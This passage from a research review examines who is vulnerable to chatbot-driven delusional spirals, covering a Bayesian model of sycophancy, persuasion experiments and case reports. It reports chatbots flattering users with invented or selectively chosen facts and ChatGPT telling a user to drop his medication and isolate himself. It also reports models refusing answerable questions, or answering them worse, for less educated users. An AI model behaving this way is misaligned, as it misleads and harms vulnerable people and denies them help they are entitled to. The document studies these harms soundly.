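Added risk is most plausible when an able person is defending their own idea. Tappin and colleagues' results on prior beliefs and Sultan and colleagues' results on welcome headlines both suggest that skilled reasoners can lean further towards what they already think, though Stagnaro and colleagues found no such tendency with numeracy. Participants in these studies judged a table or a headline and then moved on. Someone who spends weeks developing a theory with a chatbot has far more opportunity to explain away objections,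 and a good education may help them find better explanations.

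## A formal model of a rational user and an agreeable chatbot

Chandra and colleagues asked whether a delusional spiral requires a fault in reasoning, such as skillfully explaining away objections. They simulated users who had no wish to believe either answer to a question and who followed Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief given evidence. Some of these users still became nearly certain of a falsehood.

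### One round of conversation

The question has two possible answers, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". The user starts by giving each a 50% chance, and the first is true in the simulation. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, which the model draws at random from the user's current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
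2. The chatbot privately sees two facts that bear on the question, such as two of the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot picks what to say. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion just voiced, and the chatbot may invent it.
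4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that a reply is sycophantic. In the basic version, the user assumes every reply is impartial.

If vaccines were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would report a fact against them 3/5 of the time, and if they were safe, 2/5 of the time. By Bayes' rule, a message against vaccines multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and a message in their favour divides the odds by 1.5. The odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of messages against and in favour. Starting from even odds, a net 11 messages against vaccines bring the odds to 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, which is 98.9% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. A net 12 bring them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. A catastrophic spiral, in which the user reaches 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds, therefore takes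 a net 12 messages against vaccines.

An impartial chatbot supports the falsehood in 40% of rounds, so it can build that lead only through an unlucky run of facts. The chance that it ever does is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

### The effect of the sycophancy rate

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates. Spirals were significantly more common at a rate of 10% than with an impartial chatbot, and at 100% they happened in half of the conversations. A fully sycophantic chatbot presents users' own opinions to them as evidence, so the facts have no influence and users are equally likely to end up believing the truth or the falsehood. At a rate of 80%, the conversations split similarly, with some users quickly learning the truth and others becoming convinced of the opposite.

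The split comes from feedback. A user who is almost convinced of the falsehood voices it in nearly every round. Every sycophantic reply and 40% of the impartial ones then support it, so the share of supporting replies is π + 0.4(1 − π). This exceeds one half when π is above 1/6, or about 17%. Above that rate, the conversation tends to keep a convinced user convinced. Below it, the user tends to return to the truth because of the facts presented, although a user who reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood and later recovers still counts as a spiral.

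It is unclear which side of that line real chatbots are on. Chandra and colleagues suggest a realistic rate of 50% to 70%, based on the 2025 test of mathematical and medical questions mentioned earlier. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the test's overall rate of sycophantic behaviour as 58.2%, but models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one far less often. The test's questions are also very different from long personal conversations.

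Invented evidence can mislead people without any sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random claims unrelated to the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. When all its claims are random, the user's belief moves like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Heads lead tails by 12 at some point in 100 tosses about 23% of the time. The fully sycophantic chatbot causes spirals 50% of the time, more than twice as often, because each sycophantic reply makes the user more likely to ask for another of the same kind.

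Real conversations provide some evidence of such a loop. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to the chat logs of the 19 people whom Moore and colleagues had studied. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. However, the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' model leaves this out because its chatbot chooses each reply without regard to its earlier ones. The logs can show that the chatbot's delusional messages tended to precede the user's, but not that they caused them.

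### Misleading people with true statements

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping a chatbot from making things up would prevent spirals. Their chatbot reports only true facts but, when sycophantic, chooses whichever of the two available facts better suits the user. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth, so both do in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, the chatbot can choose a true fact that supports the false view, whereas an impartial chatbot would report one in 40% of rounds.

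The 64% applies only when the user has just voiced the falsehood. When the user voices the truth, the selective chatbot supports the falsehood only if both facts do, which happens 2/5 × 2/5 = 16% of the time. At the start, the user is equally likely to voice either opinion, so the chance of a message supporting the falsehood averages 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Selection does harm after chance has moved the user toward one opinion. Once a user is more than 71% sure of the falsehood, the next message from a fully selective chatbot is more likely than not to support it.

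In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, and spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even at a 10% sycophancy rate. A calculation from the same settings gives a spiral in about 15% of conversations when the chatbot always flatters by selecting true statements, compared with 50% when it always flatters and may invent claims.

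Selectively reported facts have misled people without chatbots. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's practice of publicising genuine studies that happened to favour it. The simulated policy makers used Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on results from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who forwarded only results that supported the false conclusion. In many runs, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. Large studies also helped, because they gave the propagandist fewer misleading results to pass on.

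Batista and Griffiths tested selective evidence on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence and received another example. A person who guessed "increases by two" might get 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
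|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as one told to confirm people's guesses. This shows that the mechanism works on real people, but not that it can sustain a delusion, since participants had no stake in the answer and spent a median of just over five minutes on the puzzle. Batista and Griffiths recorded participants' education but do not report whether it made a difference.

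### A user who knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then modeled a user who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, except for its sycophancy rate. This informed user initially considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then updates both the estimate of the rate and the belief about vaccines after each reply.

Such a user discounts agreement. If the chatbot can invent evidence, the first agreeing reply multiplies the odds by only 1.14, because the user expects half of all replies to agree whatever the facts are. A reply that contradicts the user still moves the odds by the full factor of 1.5, because a sycophantic reply would never contradict the user.

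The discount made spirals much rarer at every sycophancy rate. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 10% to 50%, but less common at rates of 60% and above, because the user soon noticed the constant agreement. Most users of a highly sycophantic chatbot concluded that it was unreliable, and their confidence stayed near 50%, so they avoided the falsehood but didn't learn the truth.

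For informed users, the truthful but selective chatbot was more dangerous than the one that invented evidence. Its spiral rate rose with sycophancy and was significantly above the impartial level at sycophancy rates of 20% and above. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces. Another likely reason is that a selected fact is still evidence. Even if the user knows that the chatbot always selects, its agreement should multiply the odds by 1.31, whereas agreement from a chatbot that always flatters and may invent evidence should leave them unchanged.

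These effects are real but must be small, because Bayes' rule limits how often an informed user can be badly wrong. Suppose a user starts out 50% sure of a claim and understands the source correctly. When such a user becomes 99% sure of a claim, it must be true at least 99 times in 100, so the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a false claim is at most 1 in 99. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model does not know the sycophancy rate, so this limit applies to the average over all rates, and the chance at a particular rate can exceed it.

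Chandra and colleagues compare their result to one in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even when a rational judge knows exactly how the prosecutor gathers evidence. In their example, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all. If the judge required 99% certainty, no investigation could raise the conviction rate above 30.3%. A catastrophic spiral also requires 99% certainty, so there is much less room for persuasion than in the courtroom example.

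A small increase could still affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. However, the simulated percentages cannot be used to estimate how many real users would be affected, because they depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues chose because they seemed plausible.

The model also fixes the sycophancy rate in advance, but in practice the rate may depend on how users behave. In Cheng and Reshidi's *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic. Users who check only the answers that surprise them may therefore encourage sycophancy.

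### Whether a trusting user is rational

The user in the basic version reasons correctly from the false assumption that the chatbot is not sycophantic. Whether that counts as rational depends on whether the assumption is reasonable. The user can never give it up because they assign sycophancy a probability of exactly zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose the chatbot agrees with the user 20 times in a row. The chance of an impartial chatbot doing this is at most 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A user who began with even a 1% suspicion that the chatbot always agreed would now be more than 99% sure of it.

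The informed version answers this objection by showing that sycophancy can increase spirals even among users who make no mistakes, so a spiral does not require faulty reasoning. However, the high rates all come from users who trust the chatbot completely. How well the model describes real people therefore depends largely on how they treat a source that selects what they see.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this in a laboratory in Bonn. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, whose long-run average was 100. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the answer was above or below 100, and a computer then showed them mainly numbers that agreed with the guess. They had passed a test showing that they understood this rule. In one task, people saw 130, 130, 150 and 70, while two low numbers stayed hidden. The best estimate was 103, and ignoring the hidden numbers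 gave 120. The median answer was 110. Across the tasks, 60% of participants usually gave either the correct answer or the one that completely ignored the hidden numbers. People with better school grades neglected the hidden numbers less, and a simple reminder about them roughly halved the error. Some real users thus resemble the trusting user and others the informed one, and schooling may be related to the difference.

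People seem to make some allowance for flattery from actual chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing and giving money away. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not drive people apart. People who used AI less than weekly moved together less, perhaps because they were less used to discounting flattery. These were single decisions on set tasks, and people who allow for flattery in them might still fail to do so after weeks of conversation.

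Real people could resist the chatbot better than the model's trusting user, even though that user reasons ideally. A stubborn person who moved half as far after each message would need 23 net confirmations to spiral instead of 12, and someone who ignored the chatbot would never spiral. Both would also learn more slowly from a good source. The trusting user is therefore an exception to Chandra and colleagues' claim that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people can resist. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* relies on that claim when it concludes that real people should fare worse.

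### Room for individual differences

The model does not include education, income or illness. All users within each simulation are identical, so who spirals depends only on chance. If real spirals worked this way, comparing victims with other users would show no difference between them, however large the sample. But the model assumes that people are equally susceptible, so it cannot be used as evidence that they are.

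The user's starting belief makes a large difference. Chandra and colleagues report that users who begin more confident in the truth spiral less. The table gives the chance that a trusting user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, calculated from the paper's settings with no limit on the number of rounds.

| Starting belief in the falsehood | Impartial chatbot | Always selects, but only true facts | Always flatters, and may invent |
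|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 15% | 50% |
| 69% | 1.7% | 42% | 90% |

With the truthful but selective chatbot, the user who initially leans towards the falsehood is about 14 times as likely to spiral as the user who leans away from it. Anything that affects a user's initial belief could therefore affect the risk. For example, knowledge of medicine would protect someone who asks about vaccines, and paranoia might make someone more inclined from the start to believe that a neighbour is a spy.

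Contact with other sources also matters, but the simulated user hears only from the chatbot. Roughly estimated from the model's settings, two impartial facts from elsewhere for every reply would tend to pull a convinced user back from a chatbot that always selects among true facts. It would take more than five if the chatbot always flatters and may invent facts. A retired professor who lives alone may hear fewer than that, while a shop assistant with talkative colleagues may hear more.

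## Chatbot experiments: who changes their mind

Chandra and colleagues' simulated users differ only in their starting beliefs and their luck. Real users also differ in other ways, such as education, age and trust, and experiments can test whether these differences change a chatbot's effect. Researchers usually measure a belief, assign people at random to different chatbots or instructions, and measure the belief again. Because the researchers arrange the conversation, a group can't look more susceptible just because its members use chatbots more.

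In most of these experiments, the chatbot argues for a position the researchers chose, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes its position from the user. The results are therefore more relevant to deliberate persuasion than to delusional spirals. But these experiments involve real conversations, unlike the experiments on headlines and trivia.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first of four studies, average belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without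 its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence.

Some people changed far more than the average. One participant in the second study was initially 49% confident that the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour. After a conversation with the standard GPT-4o, this person was 99% confident, the level that counts as a catastrophic spiral in Chandra and colleagues' model. After another conversation, in which a chatbot corrected the false claims, their confidence fell to 10%.

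Corrections also worked well on average. In the first study they lowered belief by 19.2 points, which left people more sceptical than at the start. But the corrections came within minutes, and people had just read that the first chatbot might have given them false information. Someone who has spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot they trust may be much harder to correct.

The effect depended heavily on the chatbot.

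| Chatbot told to argue for the theory | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 |

The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. In about 15% of those conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, and belief fell. In the rest, it still raised belief somewhat, mostly by choosing true facts that seemed to support the theory. The truthful but selective chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations works in much the same way. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions.

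People were more cautious about what they would say in public. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by about 9 percentage points after they talked to Claude or Grok, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Costello and colleagues pooled the four studies to find out who changed their beliefs most. For different kinds of people, they estimated the gap between belief change after an argument for the theory and belief change after an argument against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter. Among personal characteristics, attitudes to AI predicted the gap best. Each standard deviation of trust in AI added 5.4 points, while frequent use of AI reduced the gap by 4.2. More education reduced it by only 1.6. Age, race, religiosity and political views had no reliable association with the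 gap, and Costello and colleagues do not discuss income as a predictor.

The result for education slightly supports the usual assumption. If education worked equally in both directions, an additional standard deviation of education would have reduced the shift towards a conspiracy theory by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. Even this small difference could be due to chance (p = 0.042). If researchers tested ten unrelated characteristics that had no effect, at least one would produce a result that strong about a third of the time.

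People who trusted AI moved further towards the theory when the chatbot argued for it, but also further away when it argued against it, so a large gap is not quite the same as gullibility. Trust would help a person whose chatbot is accurate. Frequent users were less susceptible, perhaps because they have learned from experience to discount what chatbots tell them. But they also have more conversations in which something can go wrong, so their overall risk may not be lower.

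All participants started out unsure, with ratings between 25 and 75. The results therefore don't cover firm believers or the differences in starting belief that matter so much in the simulations.

### Advice that is often wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore a chatbot that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it persuaded them in this last discussion.

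| Last question | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Chatbot right on the first four | Chatbot wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

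Participants who saw the correct answers relied less on a chatbot that had been wrong. Among those who didn't see them, four wrong answers in a row made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. In one of the experiments without feedback, students rated the always-wrong chatbot as less accurate than the always-right one, but followed its advice on the last question just as often. People rarely get this kind of feedback outside a laboratory, and someone who thinks they have discovered a new law of physics can't look up whether they are right.

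Trust in the chatbot started high and fell only when people saw it fail. In a fourth experiment, participants, who were 37 on average, gave final answers that matched the adviser's in 83% of conversations with a chatbot and 65% of conversations with another participant.

Personal traits mattered less than feedback. Students in the first three experiments completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a ten-part questionnaire on traits that earlier research had linked to being easily persuaded, such as liking advertisements and acting without planning. Within each experiment, scores predicted only weakly and inconsistently who changed their answer. With the three experiments pooled, each standard deviation on the scale was associated with a 3.9 percentage point increase in the chatbot's chance of success. If the average student gave in 60% of the time, the more susceptible half would give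 in about 63% of the time and the less susceptible half about 57%. By comparison, showing students the correct answers cut the always-wrong chatbot's success in the third experiment by 27 points.

The scale's predictive power came mainly from need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Students who scored higher on it were harder to persuade, also by 3.9 points per standard deviation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition are less willing to make the effort it takes to answer a fluent argument full of information. The evidence is not strong, because after a correction for testing ten parts of the scale, need for cognition still predicted changes in confidence but narrowly missed significance for changes of answer.

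Students who considered themselves more expert in a subject began with more accurate and more confident answers, but the chatbot persuaded them about as often as it persuaded others. Knowing the answer to the particular question did help people resist. Across the four experiments, among people who were right at the start, the chatbot's estimated chance of persuading them fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. The experiments on repetition likewise suggested that specific knowledge protects people better than general ability does.

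Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so few experts took part. The students who completed the scale all came from a university's pool of psychology undergraduates and were about 21 on average. A sample like this cannot show whether people with little schooling are easier to persuade. It may also understate the importance of any trait that varies less among students than in the general population.

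Jones and colleagues also examined flattery, which is closer to sycophancy than argument is. When the chatbot flattered a person in its first message, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high, which would raise a 60% chance of winning to 79%. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed easier to win over. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle is better evidence that agreement itself raises confidence, because it was random whether people's examples fitted their guesses. Neither experiment shows whether people with less education or money are more susceptible than others to flattery or agreement.

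### Political persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in conversations about ten British policy issues. On average, chatbots moved people about 14 percentage points towards the position they argued for, compared with a chat unrelated to politics. Elite competitive debaters moved people about 8 points. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

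The chatbots' advantage seemed to come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a chatbot to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

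Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics changed the chatbots' lead over human persuaders. Only two made a significant difference, a person's initial attitude and their knowledge of the issue. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. When the researchers divided participants into 49 groups by these characteristics, chatbots did significantly better than humans in 45.

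Chatbots can have the same lead over human persuaders in two groups even if one group is much easier to persuade, so similar leads don't show that chatbots persuade the groups equally well. Suppose chatbots move less educated people by 18 points and more educated people by 10, while human persuaders move them by 12 and 4, respectively. The lead is 6 points in both groups, although less educated people are far more susceptible to the chatbot. Finding out who is susceptible requires comparing the chatbot's own effect between groups.

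Researchers paid people to take part in these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against their users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question about supporting the policy. A single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

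Low exposure partly explains the small effect. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never had one of these conversations. The content was probably also too weak, since people whose everyday conversations gave the chatbot more openings did not change their views more. In a delusional spiral, by contrast, the user raises the subject and may return to it every day, and the chatbot supports the user's view instead of arguing against it.

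The covert effect was larger among the heaviest users of the platform and among people who had used AI moderately before the study. Most of the differences between groups could have been due to chance. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 among those who did not, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Velez and colleagues do not include a breakdown by education, income or age in their main results.

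### How many people a comparison needs

Experiments often find no significant differences between groups. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, for example, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a warning about political bias made a chatbot less persuasive, but found no evidence that trust in AI or knowledge of the topic changed the warning's effect. Such results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a difference between groups is much harder to detect than an average effect.

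Suppose that N people take part in an experiment, half of them talk to a persuasive chatbot, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between the two halves. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically throws off the estimate, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To compare the effect on graduates with the effect on other people, researchers have to compare four groups: graduates with and without the chatbot, and other people with and without it. If half the participants are graduates, each group has N/4 people, and the standard error is

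√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

When an experiment compares a chatbot's effect on two equally large groups, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. Most differences are probably smaller. If the chatbot moves one group by 12.5 points and the other by 7.5, the average effect is 10 points and the difference is 5, which takes 16 times as many people to detect as the average effect. If only a tenth of participants belong to the group of interest, detecting a difference half the size of the average effect takes about 44 times as many.

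Velez and colleagues' experiment was too small to show whether people who trusted the platform were more susceptible than people who did not. The difference between the two groups was 0.039 standard deviations. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.044, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.13. Trusting people may have been slightly less susceptible than others or much more susceptible. The experiment would have needed about 26,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.039, but only 2,566 completed the final survey.

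Costello and colleagues' results are more informative, because their chatbots had large effects and they pooled four studies. If their estimate for age is about as precise as the one for education, a difference of one standard deviation in age is unlikely to change the gap by more than about 3 points, compared with 5.4 points for trust in AI. The average participant in the first two studies was 59, so the sample included many older people. Old age is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on susceptibility among people who answer online surveys, though the studies could have missed a difference of a point or two.

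The public dataset *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) could be used to test directly whether financial disadvantage predicts who changes their mind. It contains conversations between chatbots and 770 Italian adults, who each discussed one topic in four weekly sessions. It also records their education, whether they had trouble paying bills, their need for cognition and how far they thought each conversation had changed their opinion.

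Even this dataset could miss a modest effect. If a quarter of the participants had trouble paying bills, a simple comparison with the rest would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations in opinion change, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and people with money worries may have been more likely to drop out.

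### Worse answers for some users

These experiments test how different people respond to a chatbot. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) instead tested how chatbots respond to different people. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user, and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. Some questions tested common misconceptions, and others came from science exams.

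On the questions about misconceptions, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers than when they had no user description. On the science questions, Claude was again less accurate for less educated users, but GPT-4's small declines were not significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Foreign origin made much less difference for users described as highly educated, though Claude did worse for those from Iran.

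Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt didn't describe the user. It declined one technical question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". In other cases it mocked the user's way of speaking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the model could answer such questions, because it answered them for other users.

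They suggest that training on human ratings, which helps make models sycophantic, may also teach them to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. The models may also have learned prejudices against non-native speakers from their training data.

Disadvantaged people could therefore hold more false beliefs even if they are no more susceptible than anyone else, because they would receive more false answers. A survey that recorded only their beliefs would make them look more gullible.

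The experiment probably exaggerates the difference real users would see. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model wrote many of the descriptions and that these may be caricatures. Few people describe themselves before asking a science question, although chatbots that remember earlier conversations can gather similar information. Refusals harm users differently from wrong answers, because a person who gets no answer does not acquire a false belief from it.

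The experiment also dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. More recent evidence of unequal treatment concerns the quality of writing, not the truth of answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They had a model translate real requests for writing help from Chinese into English of varying fluency, then rated each request's fluency from 1 to 4 in several respects, such as vocabulary and organisation. A one-point improvement in any of these respects raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised replies.

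By this estimate, raising the rating in one respect from lowest to highest would improve a reply by 0.12 to 0.42 points. People with weak English often fall short in several respects at once, so their total disadvantage could be larger. Zhou and colleagues did not vary users' education or test closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers would have to repeat Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test on current models to find out whether less educated people still get more false answers. A version in which the described users proposed their own false theories would also show whether chatbots agree more readily with some people's mistakes than others'.

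## Case reports and chat logs of AI-associated delusions

Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment to test whether a chatbot can make people delusional would be unethical. The evidence on full delusions therefore comes from people who have already had them, through press interviews, psychiatrists' case reports and donated chat logs.

### Four people

Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025, according to Chandra and colleagues. The New York Times reported that he was 42 and emotionally fragile after a break-up when he asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. Over the next week he came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The chatbot advised him to see less of other people, stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, and take more ketamine. Torres and his mother said he had no history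 of mental illness that might cause a break with reality, though the medication suggests he already had trouble with sleep and anxiety.

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, had not finished high school. According to a newspaper report, he asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi and then spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to it. He became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he tried to warn the authorities. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be real. Brooks had been eating and sleeping too little and using cannabis. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a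 manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's own therapist doubted that he had been psychotic.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first cases in a medical journal. The patient, a 26-year-old medical professional, had worked with language models, though not chatbots, and understood the technology well. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never had psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night on the question. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and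 told her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother.

Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and went back to hospital for three days. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second episode developed largely without the chatbot's encouragement. She said she had long been prone to magical thinking.

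The fourth patient was a Danish student in his twenties. His doctors found no history of mental illness in him or his family. He had friends, a girlfriend and a close family, but in early 2025 he was finishing a master's thesis, a near relative was terminally ill, both his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks until he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me", he later told a journalist. Over about four weeks of intense correspondence, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

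His family took him to hospital on a day when he had contacted several prominent politicians. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use, and his smartwatch showed that he had generally slept about eight hours a night. He left on the fifth day and never took the antipsychotic they prescribed. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time. His psychiatrists learned how much the chatbot had contributed only when they read the log, months after his discharge. Their final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

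These four people's education ranged from an unfinished high school course to a nearly finished master's degree, and all of them were working or studying. Each spent long hours with the chatbot. At least three also had a situational vulnerability, such as a break-up, lost sleep or illness in the family. The Danish case shows that these delusions can develop without severe sleep loss, and the American woman's case shows that they can develop in someone who knows how language models work.

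### The Human Line Project

The largest known collection of cases belongs to the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, started in 2025 for people who had been through delusional spirals and for their families. In March 2026 Brisson put the number of submitted cases at 350, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. The project also says that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness.

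That percentage is the most direct evidence against the idea that only mentally ill people are at risk, but it is hard to interpret. If it is accurate, up to 40% of members did have a history, which could be higher or lower than the share among chatbot users in general. It also describes the group's members, who may not be the same people as the 350 cases. And members may disagree about what counts as a history. The Pulitzer Center published the story of a man it calls Jim, who became severely unwell while talking to the chatbot Grok. He had never had psychosis or mania, so he might reasonably say he had no history of that kind of illness. But he had been diagnosed with ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, and he had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties.

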